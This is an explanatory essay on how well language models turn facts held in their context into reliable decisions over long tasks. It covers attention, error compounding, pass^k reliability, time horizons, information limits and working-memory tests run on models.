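# Whether language models can turn what they hold in context into reliable decisions, and what their limits imply for near-term risk

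## Context, recall and what makes a decision reliable

People increasingly use large language models, which are programs that read text and continue it, to carry out long jobs with little supervision. The leading models of late 2026 can take in several novels at once and correctly state almost any fact from them when asked directly, an ability called recall. To make a reliable decision, a model must also bring together the right facts, usually without anyone pointing to them, and base its choice on them. In a long job, it has to do this many times.

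Is there a gap between what models can recall and what they take into account when they decide? If so, is it closing in newer models, and does it limit the harm that AI systems could do in the near term? The last question matters because of the inability argument, which is that a system is safe to develop or release because it lacks the abilities needed to cause the feared harm.

### Tokens and the context window

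Models read and write text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a single character, a whole word or part of a long word. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token is about four characters for Gemini models, and 100 tokens equal 60 to 80 English words. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, use 1.33 tokens per word, which is within that range.

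The context is all the text a model takes as input when it produces its next piece of text: the operator's instructions, the user's request, documents, results from tools, and whatever the model itself has written so far. The context window is the most text, in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. Two kinds of task can fill it. A long-input task, as Belcak and colleagues call it, starts with a large amount of material, such as a stack of financial reports that the model must answer a question about. In a long-horizon task, the model takes many actions, later actions depend on the results of earlier ones, and the record of actions and results grows as the work goes on.

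Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares that model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and all three have context windows of almost the same size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. The independent tester Artificial Analysis gives one million for Fable 5.2 in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the same figure that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives for the previous version. Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026) presents Carbon as the company's strongest model. AI Toolbox, a browser extension maker that checked its figures against Google's documentation, reports 1,048,576 tokens for Carbon, shared between input and output. Belcak and colleagues count about 753,000 tokens in *War and Peace*, so it fits into any of these windows with room left for *The Great Gatsby*.

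Many users work with far less than these maximums. According to AI Toolbox, people without a paid plan get 32,000 tokens in the Gemini app, about a thirtieth of what the model can handle. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for the company's newer models, 500,000 for several older ones and 200,000 for the rest. When the text exceeds the window, a chat program may silently drop the oldest part, while other systems return an error or start to behave oddly.

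### How attention reaches earlier text

Attention is the mechanism that lets a model use text from earlier in its context. For each token, the model computes a *key*, a list of numbers that works like a label, and a *value*, a list of numbers holding the information the token can pass on. For the token it is working on, it also computes a *query*. It multiplies the query and each key entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives one score per token. It then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one and takes the weighted average of the values. In symbols, with query $q$, keys $k_i$, values $v_i$ and $d$ entries per key, token $i$ gets the weight $w_i = \exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}) \,/\, \sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})$, and the result is $\sum_i w_i v_i$. The model does this many times in parallel in each layer, for every token it writes.

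Suppose the context holds a long contract and someone asks about the penalty for late delivery. The question gives rise to queries that match the keys of the penalty clause, the clause gets most of the weight, and the model can copy the figure out exactly, whether the clause stands fifty tokens back or half a million. That goes some way to explain why recall has become so good. It also suggests where trouble might come from. If nothing in the current text resembles the clause, there may be no query that matches it, and the clause can sit in the context with a weight close to zero. (This is a simplification: training can teach a model to look for standing instructions whether or not the current text resembles them.)

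Distance matters somewhat in practice. Some designs save computation by limiting part of the model to recent text. Gemma 4 31B, one of the models that Belcak and colleagues ran, mixes layers that attend to only the most recent 1,024 tokens with layers that attend to the whole context. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory in brains and AI systems, reports that models tend to give more attention to the beginning and end of the context window and are more likely to overlook the middle.

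### Short-term storage and working memory

Psychologists distinguish holding information from working on it. Repeating the digits 7, 2, 9, 4 after hearing them uses short-term storage. Saying them in reverse uses working memory, because the person has to remember the digits and rearrange them at the same time. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch made the idea of working memory prominent in 1974 with a theory in which a control system directs attention and draws on separate short-term stores. In a simple span test, which mainly measures storage, people repeat lists of growing length. In a complex span test, which measures working memory, they also do another task between the items, such as checking sums, before recalling the list. Complex span generally predicts reading comprehension and reasoning better than simple span does, so being able to recall information doesn't guarantee being able to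 reason with it.

Engineers often call the context window a model's working memory. Liang and colleagues do too, and they locate it in the key-value cache, which holds the stored keys and values of the attention mechanism. They distinguish it from the knowledge that training leaves in the model's parameters, and from outside stores, such as databases, that the model can search. The label works well enough for sorting kinds of memory, but it is misleading as a description of ability. A window of a million tokens is a measure of storage, like the length of the digit list, and we can't infer from it how much of the text a model can combine in one judgment.

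A model's context also has advantages over human working memory. People can hold only a few items and lose them within seconds unless they rehearse them, whereas text in a context stays exact until the software removes it. A model can also write intermediate results into its context and look back at them before it answers, which makes it more like a person with pencil and paper than one reciting digits backwards. For a model, the term "working memory" is therefore better reserved for what it can both hold in context and work on, which is narrower than the whole window.

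### Agents and the software around them

An agent is a model that acts in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Belcak and colleagues use about the simplest kind of agent in their experiments. The software puts the task into a first message. The model issues one command, and the software runs it and adds the command and its result to the conversation. The model then reads the slightly longer text and issues the next command, continuing until it submits its work. Much more elaborate systems are in use. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can run loosely specified engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand.

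The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. At its fortieth step, an agent has only its training and the text that the surrounding software has placed in the context for that step. This software, called the workflow, determines what text the model receives, which tools it has and what information carries over between steps. Two agents that share a model can therefore behave quite differently if their workflows differ.

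Workflows often shorten the record, partly to reduce costs. They can replace old steps with a summary or keep them in a file that the model may search. Belcak and colleagues measured three large open-weight models and found that each new token cost between 3.6 and 7 times as much with a context window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. Most agents also start afresh with every task. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that retain information between tasks, such as a coding assistant that keeps a project's conventions for weeks.

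### A spending cap in three stages

In an invented example, a small firm has an agent furnish its new office. At step 3 the agent reads the firm's brief, which sets a total cap of $12,000, including delivery. It compares shops and orders desks for $4,150, shelves for $3,275, and lamps and screens for $2,890, with delivery adding $640. At step 43 it finds four chairs at a good price, $1,380 with free delivery, and buys them. This brings the total to $12,335, which is $335 over the cap. When the owner asks what the cap was, the agent immediately gives the correct figure.

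The purchase depended on three stages, and the owner's question tests only the first, in an easy form.

That first stage is *finding*. The cap had to enter into the calculation at step 43, when the most recent text was a shop's page about chairs. The owner's question mentions the cap; the shop's page does not. The workflow may also have made finding impossible. If it had replaced the first thirty steps with a summary along the lines of "furnish the office within budget", the figure would no longer have been in the context at all. Ding and colleagues warn of this kind of loss: a summary can drop the exact identifier or date that a later action needs and still do well on tests of overall recall. (In that version of the story the agent could answer the owner only by looking the brief up again.)

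The next step is *combining* the facts. The amount left over, $1,045, was not in the text. To work it out, the agent had to collect four amounts from different places, remember that delivery counted, add them up and subtract the sum from the cap. It then had to compare the result with the price of the chairs. An agent could recall every one of those facts perfectly and still never make the comparison.

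An agent can also fail at *acting* on a correct judgment. It can work out, sometimes in writing, that the chairs will break the cap and order them anyway, perhaps because the brief also asked for a complete office and the shop's checkout didn't block the order.

All three failures look the same from the outside, because in each one the agent overspends even though it can quote the rule. Liu and Liu (2026) used the term "retrieval-integration gap" for the difference between the facts a model can state from its context and the facts that change its judgment. The chair purchase is an example if the agent failed to combine the facts it had. To find out which failure occurred, an investigator could replay the run up to step 42, ask the agent for the cap and then how much money is left, and watch what it does next. But these questions put the cap back into the most recent text, so the agent may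 do better than it would have without them. The firm has an easier remedy, which is a payment tool that adds up the orders and refuses any that would take the total above $12,000. This would have stopped the purchase whichever stage went wrong, with no change to the model.

### Reliability over repeated runs

A single overspend or a single success is weak evidence of how reliable an agent is. Models normally generate text partly at random, so the same agent with the same brief can stay within its spending cap on one run and exceed it on the next. A reliable agent keeps succeeding when the task is repeated or slightly changed, and its failures are predictable and limited.

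Researchers have two measures for the repeating part, with confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$ and pass^k is $p^k$. For eight runs the two move far apart:

| Success rate of a single run | At least one of eight succeeds (pass@8) | All eight succeed (pass^8) |
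|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 99.99% | 5.8% |
| 90% | all but 1 in 100 million | 43% |
| 99% | practically certain | 92% |

Which column matters depends on the use. Pass@8 matters to a programmer who has an agent attempt a repair eight times, tests each attempt automatically and keeps one that works. A firm that has the agent furnish eight offices, spending real money each time, needs every run to succeed, so it cares about pass^8. For a 90% chance that all eight runs succeed, it needs an agent that succeeds 98.7% of the time. The top row is relevant to time horizons, which researchers often state as the length of task at which they expect a model to succeed half the time.

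The 43% in the table applies to a single task with independent runs. Across many tasks, agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^8 scores. Suppose two agents each average 90% over ten tasks. The first succeeds nine times in ten on every task, so its pass^8 is 43%. The second always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails the tenth, so its pass^8 and pass@8 are both 90%. The second agent is much easier to use, because its operator soon learns which task not to give it.

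Pass^k is also hard to measure with few runs. Given $c$ successes in $n$ runs, a standard estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With ten runs and $k=8$, ten successes give 100%, nine give 20% and eight give about 2%. If an agent's true figure is 43%, ten runs on one task cannot give an estimate close to it. A close estimate requires many more runs or an average over many tasks.

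Neither measure covers the rest of the definition. Testing whether the furnishing agent still succeeds after small changes requires varying the job, for example by stating the cap in euros or putting the delivery charges on a separate invoice. A count of failures also leaves out their size and pattern. Going $335 over is a nuisance, while emptying the firm's account could end the business, yet each counts as one failed run. If an agent overspends one time in ten because it always forgets delivery charges, a single added check can catch the error, but if the reason is different each time, the firm has to watch every order.

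## What theory predicts about errors over many steps

Suppose an agent must get all $n$ steps right, and gets each one right with probability $p$, whatever happened on the others. As with pass^k, the chances multiply, so the chance of a run without error is $p^n$. An agent completes 100 steps without error 37% of the time at 99% accuracy per step, and 90% of the time at 99.9%.

Real agents correct some of their mistakes, compound others, and face tasks of uneven difficulty, so $p^n$ is only a starting point. Some of its assumptions make long tasks look harder than they are, and others make them look easier.

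### Small gains per step

Solving $p^n = s$ gives the number of steps at which the success rate falls to $s$, which is $n = \ln s / \ln p$. The success rate falls to 50% after about 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy and after about 693 at 99.9%. When $p$ is close to one, this number of steps is roughly 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles it, however small the error rate already is.

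Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. If a model's accuracy on single steps rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, the gains shrink from half a point to a quarter of a point, but its 50% length roughly doubles each time, from 69 steps to 138 and then 277. The arithmetic doesn't show whether developers can keep halving the error rate. It also assumes constant accuracy throughout the task, whereas in their own experiment accuracy fell as the run went on.

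How quickly errors accumulate depends on what counts as a step. An argument associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun holds that if each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, only 37% of 100-token texts come out right, and much longer texts almost never do. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replies that grammar and the surrounding text nearly determine most tokens, so only a few key tokens carry real risk. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token text each have a 1% error rate and the rest are practically safe, the text comes out right 82% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 tokens had that error rate. This more favorable result requires the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the text, which is plausible for an essay but much less so for a ledger, where every entry has to be correct.

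### A half-life for agents

The research organisation METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, rather than by the number of steps. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that METR's results could be explained by a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is $2^{-t/h}$.

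In this model, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task as to complete six ten-minute tasks in a row. Doubling the length of the work squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The horizon for any other success rate $s$ is then $h \ln s / \ln 0.5$. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours, a 99% horizon of just under nine minutes and a 99.9% horizon of 52 seconds.

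Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer, but he did not run a formal statistical comparison. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons that are a fourth to a sixth of the 50% horizons, somewhat shorter than a constant failure rate implies. Even a perfect fit would show only how success varies with task length, not that agents fail at a constant rate while working on any one task.

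### Tasks of unequal difficulty

However, the overall failure rate in a test can change over time even when the risk on each task stays constant, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half the tasks carry a constant 5% risk of failure per hour and the other half a constant 50% risk. In the first hour, 27.5% of runs fail. By the eighth hour, only about 5.5% of the remaining runs fail, because nearly all of them are on the easier tasks.

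In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Another analyst had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, $\exp(-(t/c)^\kappa)$, where $c$ sets the time scale and $\kappa$ sets whether the failure rate is constant ($\kappa = 1$) or falls over time ($\kappa < 1$). For most models, the fitted $\kappa$ was near 0.6. This greatly changes the predictions for short, high-stakes work. With $\kappa = 0.6$, the agent with the ten-hour horizon has a 99% horizon of about half a minute, compared with nearly nine minutes under a constant rate. METR's own type of curve fits slightly better still, and its 99% horizons are about twenty times as long as the Weibull ones. Ord concludes that nobody really knows the 99% horizons.

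Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the falling rate doesn't follow from the data either. If difficulty varies in a suitable way, the same curve can come from agents whose failure rate within each task falls, stays constant or rises, so measuring the curve more precisely cannot distinguish these cases.

Running each task twice helps show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same risk as one run of a two-hour task, so both short runs succeed as often as the single long one. If the rate rises during a task, doubling the length more than doubles the risk, so both short runs succeed more often than the long one. Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of falling rates, and signs of rising rates for some leading models.

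That result also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps done as a short task. Zhao tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a chain of simple sums in which each result feeds into the next. When the task was 24 steps long, 697 of 800 runs got all 24 right. When the same 24 steps opened a 48-step task, only 573 of 800 runs got them all right. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, though they added only 144 tokens. The task is artificial, and agents' tasks may behave differently. To find out, testers would have to record whether each run was still correct at fixed points along the way, because a record of which runs succeeded isn't enough.

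### Errors that the agent repairs

In the $p^n$ model, one error ruins the task, but many real errors can be repaired. For example, the office-furnishing agent could have noticed at step 44 that it was over the cap and cancelled the chairs.

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) adds a checker after each step. The checker flags a share $c$ of the errors, and the agent repairs a share $r$ of those. The checker also flags a share $f$ of the correct steps, and the agent spoils a share $b$ of those by trying to fix them. Accuracy per step changes from $p$ to $p' = p(1-fb) + (1-p)cr$, so checking helps only if $(1-p)cr$ is greater than $pfb$.

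Imagine a checker that flags 80% of errors, with an agent that repairs three quarters of the flagged errors and spoils a tenth of the correct steps flagged by mistake:

| Accuracy per step | Correct steps flagged by mistake | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | no checker | 69 |
| 99% | 2% | 116 |
| 99% | 10% | 50 |
| 99.9% | no checker | 693 |
| 99.9% | 2% | 289 |

The checker with 2% false alarms helps the weaker agent but hurts the stronger one. The stronger agent makes a tenth as many errors for the checker to catch, but takes about the same number of correct steps that it could wrongly flag. This assumes that the four rates stay fixed as agents improve, which they may not. The paper also predicts that checking matters most in long chains of steps, but treats this as a hypothesis because its data did not test it cleanly.

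Agents can also catch an error many steps after making it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models a run as clean, contaminated by an error that can still be repaired, or ruined. In its illustrative example, each step has a 3% chance of contaminating a clean run and a 5% chance of ruining a contaminated one. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of cleaning up a contaminated run, about 60% survive. Halving the rate of new errors instead of adding repair would raise survival to only about 31%.

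How often real agents recover is less clear. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The sample excludes runs that a repair saved, so it can't be used to calculate the recovery rate. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) also reports that agents seldom recover from their first mistake or even detect it, but calls this finding directional because the sample was small.

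### Errors that lead to further errors

One mistake may make the next more likely. This cannot lower $p^n$, because in that model the first error already ends the run. It matters when an agent can repair its errors, because by the time it notices one it may have several to undo.

Some evidence suggests that one error makes later errors more likely. Wang and colleagues cite results for a coding agent running GPT-4, in which 90.5% of edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. Part of that gap may exist because some files are hard to edit, which causes both the first failure and the next. Sinha and colleagues addressed this problem by inserting errors into the record of earlier steps. This lowered accuracy on later steps, except in models that reason before answering.

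Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that small inaccuracies in attention accumulate until they cross a threshold and the model produces a wrong token. Their formula has two parameters, which they interpret as a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It fit the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 well on a variety of repetitive tasks such as arithmetic, with some exceptions. The formula covers only tasks with one fixed correct output, so it leaves out most decisions an agent makes in an office.

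### Retries and votes

If a checker can recognise a correct result with certainty, the agent can keep trying, and its chance of success within $k$ attempts is pass@k, or $1-(1-p)^k$.

Retrying helps far more when each step can be checked than when only the finished job can be. An agent with 90% accuracy per step has a 0.003% chance of completing 100 steps without error. With a perfect check after each step and up to three attempts per step, accuracy per step rises to 99.9% and the agent completes the whole job 90% of the time, making an average of 111 step attempts. If only the finished job can be checked, the agent needs about 26,000 attempts at the entire job for an even chance of at least one success. In both cases, retrying works only if a failed attempt does no lasting damage.

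The formula applies to one problem at a time. If half the problems have a success rate of 50% per attempt and the other half 1%, ten attempts at each problem leave about 45% of the problems unsolved. Putting the average rate of 25.5% into the formula would give 5%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that real models' failure rate on each single problem fell exponentially with more attempts, but the average over many problems fell much more slowly, as a power law. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same result for sets of problems with enough very hard ones, where the share unsolved after $k$ attempts shrinks like $k^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is one half, halving that share takes four times as many attempts.

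Voting can replace a checker. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) asked a model the same small question repeatedly until one answer led by $m$ votes. If the model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability $p^m / (p^m + (1-p)^m)$. At 99% accuracy, a margin of three votes leaves about one error per million steps, and a margin of four leaves about one per hundred million. With this method and relatively small models, they completed more than a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, without an error.

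This is strong evidence against the idea that errors must overwhelm any long task, though the puzzle suited the method unusually well. The researchers had divided it into steps beforehand, and each step needed only a little context and had a clear answer. Nobody had given the furnishing agent a step for comparing the chairs with the remaining budget, so it had to identify that step itself. Voting also fails when a model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one. If a badly worded clause misleads the model the same way nine times in ten, adding votes makes the wrong answer more certain to win.

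### How much earlier text can reach the answer

The formulas so far take the accuracy of a step as given. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some questions are hard for a model, even when it has all the facts in context, because only a limited amount of information can travel accurately from earlier text to the point where the model writes its answer.

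They call their model of this limit the bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. The input can be cut at any point into an earlier and a later part, and only two things can cross the cut. One is a summary of the earlier part, at most $a$ bits long, which cannot depend on the later part because a language model processes each token without seeing what follows. The other is a selection of at most $b$ tokens from the earlier part, which can depend on the later part. Any amount of computation may follow. A problem is easy if some fixed $a$ and $b$ are enough for inputs of every length, and hard if the amount needed grows with the input.

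Looking up the item at a given position in a list is easy. The question gives the position, so attention can fetch that one token without a summary, and $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ are enough. Finding a stated fact in a long report is much the same problem, which fits with models' excellent recall.

Deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros is hard for a model that has only a short summary of the earlier symbols and can fetch only a few of them. In a string of 1,000 symbols, the first half may contain anything from 0 to 500 ones, so a summary needs nine bits to tell all 501 counts apart. Eight bits allow only 256 summaries, so at least two different counts must share one. If those counts are 240 and 260, and the second half contains 250 ones, the totals are 490 and 510, and the correct answers differ. The model has the same summary in both cases, so it gives the same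 answer and is wrong in one of them. Fetching a few tokens doesn't help, because the two possible first halves can be identical in the places the model looks. The full proof shows that the summary has to grow with the logarithm of the string's length, even if the number of fetched tokens grows almost as fast as the length itself.

That growth is slow, and about 20 bits are enough for a million symbols, so the claim that real models fail because of it rests on experiments. Schnabel and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models without long hidden reasoning. Most did well on the easy problems at all lengths, but by length 200 even the large models did no better than guessing on the hard ones. Similarly, when given hotel reviews, models were much better at finding the one negative review in a set than at deciding whether most of the reviews were positive.

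This may explain part of the retrieval-integration gap. Quoting the spending cap is a lookup, while adding up every order in a growing record is closer to the counting problem and gets harder as the job goes on. Still, BAPO only describes a limit on information, and Schnabel and colleagues say they don't know what causes it. A model can also fail on problems rated easy, for example because of how its tokenizer splits up a number.

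### What written reasoning changes

A model that writes out a running count needs only the last count and the next symbol to continue. Schnabel and colleagues proved more generally that, with enough written reasoning, a two-bit summary and three fetched tokens per step suffice for any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve, though the number of steps may be impractically large.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that, for the counting problem and two other hard ones, the length of the reasoning must grow at least in proportion to the input. They then tested GPT-5.2 on inputs of up to about 100 items. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens rose roughly in line with the size of the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens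 on counting problems with 101 symbols, and its accuracy still dropped to about 75% on the longer ones.

A model may not use a workable method even when one is available. When GPT-5.2 was told to count one symbol at a time in its answer, with its hidden reasoning switched off, it often refused or gave a wrong total without counting step by step. Long reasoning also brings back the $p^n$ problem, since each written step can go wrong. If a model miscounts one symbol in 10,000 and never checks its work, it has an even chance of counting about 7,000 symbols without an error.

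Very long inputs could require more reasoning tokens than a model can write. At one token per symbol, counting a million symbols would take a million tokens, and GPT-6 Astra can write at most 128,000 at a time. The proof establishes only how the requirement grows, so the true number per symbol could be lower. An agent that can run code, a case BAPO does not cover, would avoid the problem with a short program. Code helps less when each item calls for judgment, as when an agent has to decide which of 5,000 emails bear on a dispute. The agent can read them one by one and keep notes, but then the result depends on those notes.

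## Short tests of holding information against working on it

If a model can easily look up a fact but struggles to combine many, the tests psychologists use to separate storage from working memory should show the difference. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave a set of these tests to six open models from 2024, a small and a large version each of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. The models answered without written reasoning, so the results describe a generation that the leading models have since surpassed. Because wording can affect a model's score, the researchers used 30 variants of the instructions.

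### Digits, cards and letters

In the digit span test, the model repeats a list of digits, either in order or backward. Complex span tests put another task between the items to remember. In operation span the model checks sums, and in reading span it judges whether sentences make sense. In the n-back test, letters arrive one at a time and the model decides whether each matches the one $n$ places earlier.

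Card sorting tests whether a model can work out a hidden rule and notice when it changes. Suppose a card shows two red triangles and the options are one red circle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue triangles. The first option is correct if the rule is color, the second if it is number and the fourth if it is shape. The model learns only whether its choice was right. After 10 to 15 cards the rule changes without warning, and the test continues for 102 cards.

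The flanker test measures whether a model can ignore distractions. The model must give one answer if the middle letter of a string is X or C and another if it is V or B. In B B C B B, the outer letters correspond to the wrong answer.

| Test | Six models of 2024, answering directly | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% (typical limit: 7 digits) |
| Reversing 15 digits | 0–83% | 0% (typical limit: 5 digits) |
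| Operation span | 92–99% | 53% |
| Reading span | 66–98% | 48% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |
| Card sorting | 12–52% | 77% |
| Flanker, conflicting letters | 40–60% | 95% |

The models copied 50 digits almost perfectly, but many failed to reverse 15. Llama 3.1 70B succeeded 83% of the time and Qwen2 7B never did. The models still reverse digits better than people do, but much less well than they copy them.

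The models did fall short on card sorting. With the instructions that people normally get, most of them scored 30% to 32%, while picking one of the three rules at random for each card would score about 33%. Some versions of the prompt told the models to keep the rule after a correct answer and switch after a wrong one. Following this strategy exactly produces about two errors per rule change, so it should score at least 80% even if the rule changes every ten cards. The six models scored between 20% and 52% with the strategy in the prompt, so they didn't apply it consistently.

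The models also made different mistakes from people, who most often go wrong on this test by sticking with the old rule after it has changed. The models rarely did that because they seldom settled on a rule, and some found one but then drifted away from it. Their accuracy fell as the conversation grew longer.

### Later models and written reasoning

De Langis and colleagues also tested a few small models that reason in writing before they answer. Reasoning greatly improved accuracy on the flanker test's conflicting strings, from 47% to 91% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and from 64% to 98% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. But the models used hundreds or thousands of tokens for something people do in under half a second. Card sorting hardly improved. The reasoning version of Llama scored 14% to 30%, no better than the ordinary one, and Qwen3-8B scored 22% to 53%, depending on the prompt.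 The models were often still reasoning when they reached the 30,000-token limit.

Stronger reasoning models don't have this trouble. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave a card-sorting test to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and compared them with 11 volunteers. When the cards were presented as text, the best models matched or exceeded the human range. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, had already reported human-level card sorting in models that process images.

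Recent models no longer struggle to reverse digits either, at least for lists of moderate length. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) tested nine models and 50 people. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reversed lists of 20 digits, the longest in the test, while people averaged 5.9. Qwen3-8B also reached 20 with its reasoning switched off, so written reasoning can't fully explain the results. The older Llama 3 8B managed about 9.

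Open models in general are still better at holding information than at working on it. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 of them, 51 of which answered directly. On average, the models were more accurate than people at repeating nine digits (75% against 33%) but less accurate at reversing three (61% against 96%). They also took a text version of the Stroop test, in which the task is to name a color and ignore a color word. When the word conflicted with the color, the models' accuracy fell from 93% to 56%, while people's fell only from 98% to 93%. These averages include models with fewer than half a billion parameters and are a poor guide to how the best models perform.

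The larger models still struggle with images. Neuroscience News reports on a Stroop study that used words printed in colored ink. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% on very short lists to 15% on lists of 40 words, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also failed almost completely on long lists. Haznitrama and colleagues used a search task in which a model opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already shown to be empty. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when given only images of the boxes and 0.99 when also given a text description. The text added no new facts, and the researchers conclude that models struggle to manipulate information they already have. But a model that misreads the images would show the same improvement, so the result is weaker evidence about working memory than it first appears.

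The image results also varied a lot between runs. Over three identical runs of the easier version, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.38.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else has made

Card sorting requires a model to work out what to do and then do it. Sinha and colleagues removed the first difficulty. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. If the total is 57 and the next word is "doubt", which the dictionary lists as −64, the correct reply is −7.

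Without written reasoning, all but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. By the $p^n$ formula, that implies an average error rate of more than 4% per turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

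To find the source of the errors, the researchers split the task up. Models could look up numbers or add two numbers almost perfectly, however many turns they did this for. When they received each number directly and only had to keep the total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined much faster when they had to look up the number and keep the total at once. The errors came from updating a changing quantity while doing something else, not from recall or arithmetic. People do something similar in a complex span test.

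Part of the decline came from the models' own earlier mistakes. The researchers replaced the record of past answers with one containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each update against the total just before it, so a wrong total carried forward didn't count as a new error. With a fully correct record, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the record rose, and larger models were no less prone to this. This may be because models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another.

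Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have directed these models toward the right result instead of a plausible continuation. They also suggest that the software may have protected the models by removing their earlier reasoning from the record, so that they reasoned about each turn afresh.

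Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. In another version of the task, the model received many words at once and had to give their sum. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six. With reasoning, the longest sums that leading models of 2025 got right at least 80% of the time were:

| Model | Words added in one turn |
|---|---|
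| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one per 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one per 540. A test of short sums would barely show this difference.

The task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues regard success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. They also looked for the same problem in annotated records of failed agent runs. They estimate that between 20% and 48% of the failures on three benchmarks resembled it, with an agent repeating an earlier mistake until the run failed. That estimate depends on their own reading of the annotations, and agents can repeat mistakes for other reasons, such as failing to find a better approach.

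### What a human test measures in a model

In a digit span test, the list stays in the model's context throughout, so repeating it is copying, and Hou and colleagues warn that their span results are not estimates of capacity. The list also stays in context when the model has to reverse it, so the fairer comparison is arguably with a person who has the list on paper. That person would have little trouble reversing 15 digits, but the 2024 models often failed.

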